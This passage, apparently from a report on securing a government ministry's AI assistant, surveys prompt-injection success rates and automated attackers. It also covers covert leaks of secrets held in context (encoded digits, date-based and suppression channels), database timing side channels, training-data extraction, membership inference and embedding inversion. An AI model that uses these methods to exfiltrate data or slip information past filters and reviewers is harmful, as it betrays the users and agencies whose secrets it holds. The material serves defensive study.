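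About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and no model resisted them all. Even Opus 4.5, the most resistant, failed in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks worked more often on agents using tools for jobs such as finance or health care (4.8%) than on coding agents (2.5%). The ministry's assistant is closer to the first group.

The rules gave participants advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas the impostor would have to guess what the ministry's assistant can do. But participants had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several letters. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They add that even a low rate matters when an agent handles thousands of outside texts a day.

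Successful attacks often worked on several models. The researchers tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, and between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An agency that changes supplier may therefore remain exposed to attacks written for its old model.

Newer models do better. Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 of the competition attacks that worked most widely. They show how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts:

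| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released a successor to its own model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

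These rates depend heavily on the attacks used. In July, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 put that model's rate at 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, apparently mainly because Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. The two tests also used somewhat different safeguards, so the comparison is not exact.

An improved automated attacker made a much larger difference. Gray Swan's Shade program refines its attacks by trial and error. The version in regular use succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks. A new version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes that inspect incoming text for injected instructions, the rate fell to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

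Some of those failures came from another model. Anthropic's safety classifiers pass certain requests, mostly in coding, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the results include its answers. In the Fable 5.1 test, all of the new attacker's successes came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Gray Swan had also trained Shade on the same scenarios that it used in the test and allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, and few outsiders could practise so thoroughly on a ministry's own system. Still, an agency that knew only the 2.68% figure would have had a poor idea of what a better-prepared attacker could do.

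The most encouraging results are for agents that use a web browser. With Anthropic's full safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that the problem might be solved for browsers. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 either, in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. But the attackers in that second test had developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. And even if all 1,100 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.3%.

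Governments have less information about how well many of the models they use resist injections. The most detailed figures are for Claude, which the Pentagon has been removing, while GenAI.mil runs Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. A VentureBeat comparison in spring 2026 found that OpenAI's system card reported injection tests in one setting, with known attacks, and that Google's gave no injection results. Outside tests fill part of the gap. Reflection, one of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, has entered its Beam model in a public contest with prizes for successful injections, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The contest targets agents in the software that customers use, so its results should be more informative about working systems.

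### What repeated attempts add

Someone who hides instructions in a letter can send another if the first one fails. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − (0.99)^100, or about 63%.

Under the same assumption, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and 693 if it has a 0.1% chance. If the model improves tenfold, the attacker therefore has to send about ten times as many letters, which takes little effort if nobody notices them.

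Published results for several models show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 on tasks where the model controls a computer screen. The other two rows come from Anthropic's cards.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
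|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The measured rates are lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the September test of screen control, five of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the odds against all five falling in one scenario would have been about 38,000 to one. In July, too, every success against Opus 5 in screen control fell in a single scenario. An attacker who finds a task the model handles badly may need only a few attempts, even if repeated attempts on other tasks would fail.

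An attacker can learn from each failure what to change, and can reuse an attack that succeeds. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, even though these were among the hardest to beat. The formula leaves out this learning and reuse, so it can understate the danger from an attacker who adapts.

A government that standardises on one assistant faces a greater chance of many failures at once, even if the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose an attacker sends the same letter to 1,000 officials whose assistants run the same model, and the attack succeeds 1% of the time on average. If the outcomes were independent, about ten assistants would follow the hostile instruction. If the outcomes were all the same, there would be a 99% chance that none would and a 1% chance that all 1,000 would. Real cases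 fall between these extremes, because the assistants share a model and receive the same letter, but the officials' files and questions differ.

Repeated attempts also give defenders a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attempts and the failures may reveal them. Logging helps less if an attacker has practised on another copy of the model and sends a ministry only one malicious letter.

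## How a model gives away secrets held in its context

A model can disclose a secret even if nobody has planted a hostile instruction for it to read. The secret only has to be in the model's context while the model writes for someone who shouldn't learn it. The secret often gets there because a search returned a document that the user isn't allowed to open.

### Checking permissions before the search

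Suppose a junior official at the transport ministry asks about quay repairs, and retrieval returns the internal note, which the official isn't allowed to open. The model will probably use the note because it is relevant, and the official will read the ministry's highest sum in a summary. *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, a commentary by a contractor's executive on Federal News Network, describes a classified case in which an analyst gets an answer based on a document above their clearance. The answer is itself a spillage, even though the analyst never sees the document.

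*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to keep a model from reading documents that its user may not open. The software can keep each class of document in a separate store and search only the stores open to the user. It can attach access rules to every stored passage and apply them as it searches. Or it can search everything and drop the forbidden passages before the model reads them. The third is the easiest to build, but the paper rates it "insufficient alone" for regulated data, because a single faulty filter would let a forbidden passage reach the model.

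A database that searches all records and then filters out the ones a user may not see can leak information even when the filter works perfectly. Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied such databases in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a query that matches a hidden record takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, because the software has to check the record before removing it. The user sees an empty result both times but can tell from the delay whether a hidden record matched.

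One such answer reveals little, but databases also accept questions about ranges. If a hidden field holds a sum below £1 million, a user can ask whether it is above £500,000, keep halving the remaining range, and reach the exact pound in about 20 questions. Espiritu and Cash used such searches to reconstruct whole hidden records. In the text-search programs Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, hidden documents affected the relevance scores of visible results, which was sometimes enough to recover approximate text. An official who types questions into an assistant has less control over the query than these attackers had, though an agent with a database tool may give its user much more.

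Checking permissions first often stops PostgreSQL from using its indexes, so the software has to read the entire table. Separate stores duplicate documents, and the number of stores grows quickly as access rules combine. Attaching access rules to every passage avoids the duplication, but someone has to update every affected passage when permissions change.

Using a model to guess what a user may see is a poor substitute for a fixed filter. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes an AI filter that inferred access from the user's role. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

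Someone other than the person asking may also read the model's answer. For example, a senior official might have permission to open the internal note when the port manager who receives the assistant's letter does not. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that software should check the permissions of everyone involved before any content reaches the model. In this case, the software should leave the note out or ask the official for explicit consent to include it.

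Their example shows how a secret can get past an employee who reads the draft. An outsider's email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the day of the month that matches the figure in millions. The assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May, the employee sees nothing wrong and sends it, and the outsider learns that the revenue is $7 million. A filter for financial figures would miss the leak because the draft contains only a date. The stricter check would have kept the revenue out of the context, but it would also stop the ministry's assistant from using any internal file in a letter to an outsider unless an official agreed.

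All these checks depend on the permissions being right. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. Michael Bargury, whose company sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that older systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people. An assistant removes that effort, so an official who asks an ordinary question may receive a misfiled note in the answer.

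### The Copilot label failure

Labels can still protect secrets when permissions are too wide. For example, an administrator can write a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from processing any email or file labelled "Confidential". But Microsoft has confirmed that Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in early 2026 despite such rules.

Customers reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and later said it had deployed an update worldwide, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

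The flaw did not give employees access to each other's mailboxes. Microsoft maintained that users saw only material they already had permission to view, digit.fyi reports. The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS said that the contents of any emails stayed with the people who had written them and that no patient information was exposed, TahawulTech reports.

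A government should still take the failure seriously, because a rule of this kind is meant to keep certain text out of an AI system no matter who is asking, and for some weeks it failed to do so.

Even a working rule can let some information out. Office365ITPros tested Copilot after the repair with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot withheld the content, but its answer showed that it had found an internal reference. If a project's existence is secret, an answer like this would reveal it to the user.

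Labels also protect only the files that carry them, and only where a rule enforces them in Copilot. Bertram (2026) warns administrators in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a "Highly Confidential" label does not show that any such rule exists. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files out of its Cowork assistant's answers, with release estimated for January 2027.

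### Asking for the secret, openly or in disguise

A system's designers put some secrets in the context deliberately. An agent may hold a database password, or an official may want the assistant to consider a spending limit without quoting it. The simplest attack is to ask the model for the secret.

A 2024 study cited by Holtzman and West (2026) in *Can You Keep a Secret?* found that models revealed private information 39% to 57% of the time despite instructions to protect it. More recent models did much better on a simpler test. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and made 160 direct requests for it, some of which told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. None of the requests recovered the number.

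A disguised request asks for something else that contains the secret or lets the user work it out. The user may ask for a translation, a role-play or an encoded version, or approach the subject gradually over several turns. A filter that searches the answer for the secret will miss it if it appears in another form. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, therefore advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts where possible and to assume that a user may recover the prompt.

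Fairoze and colleagues used elaborately disguised requests to try to extract a nine-digit US Social Security number from a personal assistant agent's files. They trained a separate model by trial and error to write messages that made the agent reveal the first digit through the number of exclamation marks in its reply. A follow-up message then asked for the other digits in the same code. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and all nine digits in 52. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they recovered the first digit in 62 and all nine in 29. About 350 direct requests to each agent had revealed none of the digits.

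Claude also wrote out the number in plain text in 69 of the 70 trials, which Gemini never did, so a simple filter would have stopped most of the attacks on Claude. This experiment was a form of prompt injection, because the attacker designed the signal and got the model to send it. Its success rates don't measure how much a model gives away when nobody shapes its output.

### Secrets that affect ordinary answers

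Every token a model generates depends on the whole context, so a secret can change an answer on an unrelated subject. Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story. Yet a model shown two stories could pick the one written with a given secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One model whose secret was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument with warm amber wood.

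When told to avoid every association with the secret word, most models overcompensated. One model whose secret was "patience" wrote about a man hurling plates and driving too fast. The guessing model then usually picked the wrong story, but an observer who knows to reverse the guess learns just as much. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same jokes whatever the secret was. A secret influences the output most when the model has many equally good ways to continue.

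Fairoze and colleagues define this kind of leakage through a predicate inference game. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether the secret begins with 7. A challenger chooses a model and a hidden context. The attacker sends a fixed number of permitted prompts, reads the answers and guesses yes or no. The attacker sees only the text any user would see, not the model's weights or probabilities.

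The attacker prepares by practising on the public version of the same model. They put secrets of their own choosing into its context, send it prompts and record the answers. From these records they estimate P(r | p, b), the probability of answer r to prompt p when the truth about the predicate is b (1 for yes, 0 for no). During the game they multiply these probabilities over all the answers they have received:

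L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

They then choose whichever value of b gives the larger product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model asked for random digits normally writes a 7 one time in ten, but only one time in a hundred when 7 is its secret. A list of 30 digits with no 7 has a probability of about 74% if the secret is 7 and about 4% if it isn't, so such a list is roughly 17 times as likely when the secret is 7.

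To recover whole numbers, the researchers treated each digit as a question with ten possible answers and trained small language models to read the digits from the large models' output. They told each large model to keep a random number secret and then sent it harmless requests, such as for a list of random numbers or a recipe. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. These results come from the most revealing combination of request and decoding method:

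| Length of secret | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Always correct on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Whole secret always correct on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole secret correct 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of digits correct on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% per digit |

To get the 82% result, the attacker had to choose each request based on the previous answer. After working out the first digit, the attacker asked for random numbers beginning with it, then did the same for each later digit. With fixed requests, the rate on Opus 4.6 was 44%. The attack still counts as passive because each request was harmless and the model did nothing unusual, but someone who could only read a ministry's outgoing letters could not carry it out.

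When the secret was an eight-digit number, most of the leakage was in the leading digits. The attack always recovered the first digit on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That does little to help an attacker guess a password, since ten million possibilities remain. But if the secret is the most a ministry would pay, the first digit may be most of what the other side in a negotiation wants to know.

Fairoze and colleagues also report channel entropy, which is the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret, in bits. They take the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the decoder gave to each correct digit, average it over the test secrets, and add up the results for all the digits. A two-digit secret has 100 equally likely values, so the attacker's uncertainty starts at log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and would be zero if the attacker were certain and right. The best attack left 0.54 bits on Gemini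 3.1 Pro and 2.06 on Opus 4.6. The second figure equals the uncertainty among about four equally likely values, even though the attack's best guess was always correct.

Models leaked the most when asked for lists of numbers as long as the secret, and almost nothing about two-digit secrets when asked for open-ended writing. In another test, the researchers used 178 prompts from real users and removed every digit from the answers. A decoder still recovered a single-digit secret 61% of the time on Opus 4.6, so the wording alone carried information about it.

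The effect extends to facts in ordinary language. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one invented user and asked for routine documents such as emails. A trained classifier then predicted which facts had been in the context. Its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a model that looked for the facts in the text. From a work email, the classifier detected that the context included the user's reading about adoption, which the email never mentioned. The gap was smaller when the researchers set the classifier to the other model's low false-alarm rate. It then detected 14% of the facts, against the other model's 8%.

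### Suppression

The researchers attribute the leak to suppression, in which a model avoids the value it has to protect, so an attacker can look for a number that is missing or unusually rare in its output. They define suppression as 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ, where P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret and 10⁻ᴺ is the share expected by chance. The score is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes the secret as often as chance would predict. Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 with two-digit secrets, which means it wrote the secret a little over a third as often as expected by chance.

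Models that suppressed more generally leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leaked and those that barely did. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Opus 4.6 but leaked less, so suppression seems to be a better predictor of whether a model leaks than of how much. A test that included several other numbers of the same length in the context provides stronger evidence. The decoder recovered the protected number far above chance on four of the six models tested, but never did so for the unprotected numbers.

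If suppression is the cause, a more forceful order to keep a secret could make the secret easier to find. This happened with Opus 4.6. With a one-line instruction to keep a two-digit number private, the decoder got 5.4% of the digits right, below the chance rate of 10%. Accuracy rose to 64.3% with a long formal policy, of the kind a security office might well write, that forbade the model to state, paraphrase or encode the number or to confirm guesses about it. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

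This comparison used only ten test secrets and one run. The decoder was also trained on just one of the five instructions, so an attacker who trained a decoder on the one-line version might have done better against it.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put four-digit PINs in the context of Qwen3-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and asked it for lists of random even numbers. An attacker with the weights can put a candidate PIN in the context and compute how probable the observed lists would then be. From about 20 lists, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, even after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a near copy. Stricter instructions reduced the leakage. In a test with five possible answers, accuracy fell from 79% under the ordinary instruction to 44% when the instruction warned of an audit for leaks, which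 was still above the 20% expected by chance.

The two teams used different models and different wording, and either could explain the disagreement. Some of Bhardwaj and colleagues' instructions told the model to act as if the password did not exist, whereas the long policy mainly listed prohibitions on revealing it. An agency would have to test its own model to know what its instruction does. Removing the instruction is not safe either. When Holtzman and West dropped the request for secrecy, four of the five main models gave away their secret word in 97% to 100% of comparisons.

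Several conditions limit the method of Fairoze and colleagues. The attacker must know the length of the secret, which is easy for a PIN or a case number in a standard format but harder for a sum of money. The instruction must name the protected value, because a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid. The attacker also needs to know which model is in use and practise on it, and a government's specially trained version may not be publicly available.

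Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, largely resisted the attack. Neither leaked more than chance overall for secrets of four or more digits, although the attack recovered the first digit of eight-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast more than 30% of the time. Resistance may trade off against ability. The researchers found that leakage rose over successive stages of training in an open model, and they suspect that models that follow instructions better leak more.

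Real contexts also contain more information than most of these tests included. With other numbers present, average recovery of a complete four-digit secret was at most 2.3%, which is 230 times the chance rate but far below 82%. The 82% figure is also the best result from many combinations of request and decoder, so the extra numbers may not explain the whole difference. There is strong evidence that secrets affect unrelated answers, but only weak evidence about how often an outsider could exploit this in a working government system.

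### Noninterference

Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make a model's output almost independent of the protected value. The strict form of this requirement, called noninterference, is that what an observer sees must not vary with the secret. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rule has to apply to probabilities. For any prompt p, any answer r and any two possible secrets s and s′, it requires P(r | p, s) = P(r | p, s′). An attacker who compares likelihoods then gets the same result for every candidate secret and can only guess.

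A ministry can meet this standard for documents that a task does not need. If the software checks permissions before it searches and leaves the internal note out of the context, changing the figure in the note cannot change the assistant's answer. Filtering after the search does not meet the standard, because the delay still depends on the hidden record. Nor did the repaired Copilot, because its answer would have been different if the labelled email had not existed.

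An assistant that has to use the secret cannot fully meet the standard. Suppose the ministry will pay at most £400,000 towards the quay, and the assistant answers the port manager's proposals. It accepts a proposal of £390,000 and declines one of £410,000. If the limit had been £420,000, it would have accepted both. Its replies therefore depend on the secret, and the port manager now knows the limit lies between the two proposals. Five more well-chosen proposals would narrow that £20,000 range to £625.

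To satisfy noninterference, the assistant would have to give the same reply whatever the limit was, so it could not apply the limit. Better training would not remove this conflict between keeping the limit secret and applying it, and a human negotiator faces it too.

The ministry can still control how much each reply reveals. Ordinary software could compare the request with the limit and pass only the word "accept" or "decline" to the model, which would write the letter. The wording could then reveal nothing more about the limit, and the software could cap the number of proposals. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend separating sensitive records in this way from the context that produces visible answers. This works when someone can reduce the secret's role to a simple rule in advance. An assistant that summarises an intelligence report for a less cleared reader has to work from the sensitive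 text itself, and nobody can list beforehand every way that text might affect the summary.

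## Recovering training data by asking questions

Leaving the internal note out of the context protects the ministry's highest sum only if the model did not learn the figure in training. Fine-tuning on several thousand old letters may have left some of their text in the weights. Permission checks cannot protect that text, because every user gets answers from the same weights.

### Why models memorise

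Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in each text. The model can often predict that token from a general pattern, such as "sincerely" following "Yours". But no general pattern predicts the port manager's telephone number, so the model can improve its prediction only by storing the digits.

Models have plenty of room to memorise several thousand letters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The models memorised until they reached that limit, then relied more on general patterns. By this estimate, a model with one billion weights can hold about 450 megabytes. The original training will have used much of that space, but the letters take up perhaps ten or twenty megabytes.

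Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. Research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models reproduce repeated text more often, and that larger models memorise more after fewer repetitions. *Hubble* (2025) showed that models memorise a password better when it appears once in a small training set than once in a large one. Models can also forget sensitive text that appears only early in training.

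Fine-tuning on an agency's files is risky because the data set is small, the model trains on it last, and developers usually run through it several times. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), 16 passes through the data produced near-perfect memorisation whether the set had 200 examples or 3,200. The repetition also improved the models' reasoning, so a team that tunes for quality may choose the settings that cause the most memorisation. Later training doesn't reliably remove memorised text. A study described in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) found that much of what models memorised in fine-tuning survived further training on human feedback.

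Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret must appear in fine-tuning data before it can be recovered from the model. They put email addresses and telephone numbers into the data between one and 50 times, then gave each model the words that came before a value and checked whether it supplied the value. With ten copies, they recovered 64% of the values from a Llama model with one billion weights and 88% from a Gemma 2 model with two billion. From a Gemma 3 model, they recovered almost none with ten copies but 62% with 50. Training made three passes over the data, so ten copies meant 30 exposures.

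The number of copies caused the increase, rather than differences between the values. When the researchers used the same 50 values throughout, they recovered none from Gemma 2 at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, because part of the fine-tuning had taught the models to pick out personal details, but these are also very small models, and larger ones tend to memorise more. The port manager's number could easily appear ten times in a ministry's files, since it is at the foot of every letter the port sends.

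### Extraction

An attacker extracts training text by getting the model to write it out. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes extraction from memorisation, which is a property of the weights. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. The attacker sees the same answers as any other user and needs only an account and, usually, some words that come just before the target text.

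Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues first showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that language models could reproduce training text word for word. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed the same for ChatGPT, despite its safety training meant to prevent this. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a match that long by chance.

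Researchers have since extracted whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book and counted text as recovered only if it appeared in near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. The main stage of the attack on that novel cost about $120 with Claude and less than $10 with each of the others.

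These are the best results from settings that differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the four suppliers. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The attack failed on a novel published after the models' training had ended, as expected if the models were reproducing memorized text.

A ministry letter is harder to extract than a famous novel because the novel appears on the web in many copies, while the letter may exist in only one. The attacker would also struggle to target a particular letter, since its opening words are easy to guess but thousands of other letters begin the same way. Extraction is therefore most dangerous for text that recurs and has a distinctive lead-in, such as a named person's contact details or a standard paragraph about one project.

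Fine-tuning can also bring back text from a model's original training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced exact passages of up to about 460 words. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public at several stages of training. They could extract much of the text from the original model, almost none after safety training, and most of it again after fine-tuning on novels, which shows that safety training had hidden the text without removing it.

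Liu and colleagues' headline figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper objects that it counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and that the summaries supplied some of the wording. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on machine-written stories still scored 19.4% on one novel, which Liu and colleagues treated as close to zero. In their tests across different authors, only 5.6% of the matched text was in runs of more than 50 words, although such runs covered 69% of one short novel. Cooper accepts that the long passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can uncover memorised text. An agency that fine-tunes a bought model may therefore weaken the supplier's protection of its own training data.

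### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Whether it was can itself be a secret. Suppose the ministry's fraud unit fine-tunes a model on its case files, and a contractor has a copy of a letter accusing it of fraud. If the contractor can show that the model was trained on the letter, the contractor knows the unit has a file on it.

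To test whether a model was trained on a document, an attacker needs the document and the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Many chat services do not show these probabilities, but anyone with the model's weights can compute them. Training on a document makes its tokens more probable. But common phrases are probable anyway, so a strong attack compares the model's probabilities with those from reference models that were not trained on the document.

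Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion weights to test the strongest version of this attack. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a training document a higher score than a document the model has not seen. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. When models saw each text once, as in ordinary training, AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the data and trained on it twice.

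Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a late stage of the official training of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, and added one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The public version of the model, trained on the same data without the additions, gave them a nearly perfect reference, but the AUC for documents seen once was only 0.767. With one threshold for all kinds of document, set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the attack caught 3.8% of the used ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind caught 31.4%.

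An attack with a 3.8% detection rate is nearly useless for determining whether a single file was in the training data. If an attacker tests 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, the attack will correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99.

The danger is greater for whole collections because small signals from many documents add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. An attacker whose only reference was an earlier public version of the model would need 87 pairs. If a ministry fine-tunes an open model, its opponents can download the original to use as that reference. The attack also caught most single documents once the model had trained on them four to eight times, at a 1% false alarm rate. Fine-tuning with several passes over the data may reach that number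 even if no files are duplicated.

Membership tests, which estimate whether a piece of data was used in training, poorly predict what an attacker can extract. One score that Noor and colleagues tried separated training data from other data almost perfectly on several models, with AUC above 0.96, but was barely better than guessing, at 0.544, when used to predict which training values would be extracted. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership test results and extraction. An agency that wants to know what training data its model will reproduce has to try extracting it.

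### Inverting the codes in a document store

A ministry that never trains a model on its files may still keep a second, less obvious copy of them. Many retrieval systems convert each stored passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps 1,000 or 1,500 numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. Because embeddings look meaningless, an administrator may protect them less carefully than the documents.

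An attacker can use inversion to turn the numerical codes back into text without putting any questions to the ministry's assistant. They need a stolen copy of the codes and, for most methods, access to the program that made them, which is often a commercial service open to anyone. They train a model on their own pairs of texts and codes. The model guesses the hidden text, encodes the guess, compares the result with the stolen code and corrects the guess.

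In 2023 this method recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its most successful setting. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied it to newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The health requests may have been easier to recover because many use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Each text was about one sentence long, so these rates do not apply to the much longer passages a ministry might store.

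Attackers also need less data and access than before. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method from the same year that needs only the ability to query the encoder, not leaked pairs of text and code. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, needed neither the pairs nor access to the encoder. They translated unknown codes into a form that another model could use, which let them infer sensitive attributes of the documents but not recover the text word for word.

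One proposed defence multiplies every code by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) rejects it because, if each code is drawn as an arrow, the multiplication changes the arrow's length but not its direction, and an attacker can reset all the arrows to the same length. Adding random noise hinders inversion, but it also blurs the similarities that the search depends on. The safest course is to give the codes the same classification and access rules as the documents.

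### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the one defence against memorisation that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The idea, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is to train in such a way that the finished model would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a data set, D′ the same set without one record, and S any collection of possible finished models. The procedure satisfies the definition if

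P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0 the record changes nothing, and larger values allow it more influence. The number δ is a very small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

Suppose the contractor thinks there is a 1% chance that the fraud unit trained on the letter, so the odds are 1 to 99. If ε is 2, examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4 (ignoring δ). This raises the contractor's estimate to at most about 7%, regardless of the attack or how much computing power it uses. The limit is 60% at ε = 5 and 97% at ε = 8, where the guarantee provides very little protection.

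Developers usually achieve this by capping how much any single example in a training batch can move the model's weights, then adding random noise to the combined change. The noise hides patterns that appear in only one example, while the model can still learn those that appear in many.
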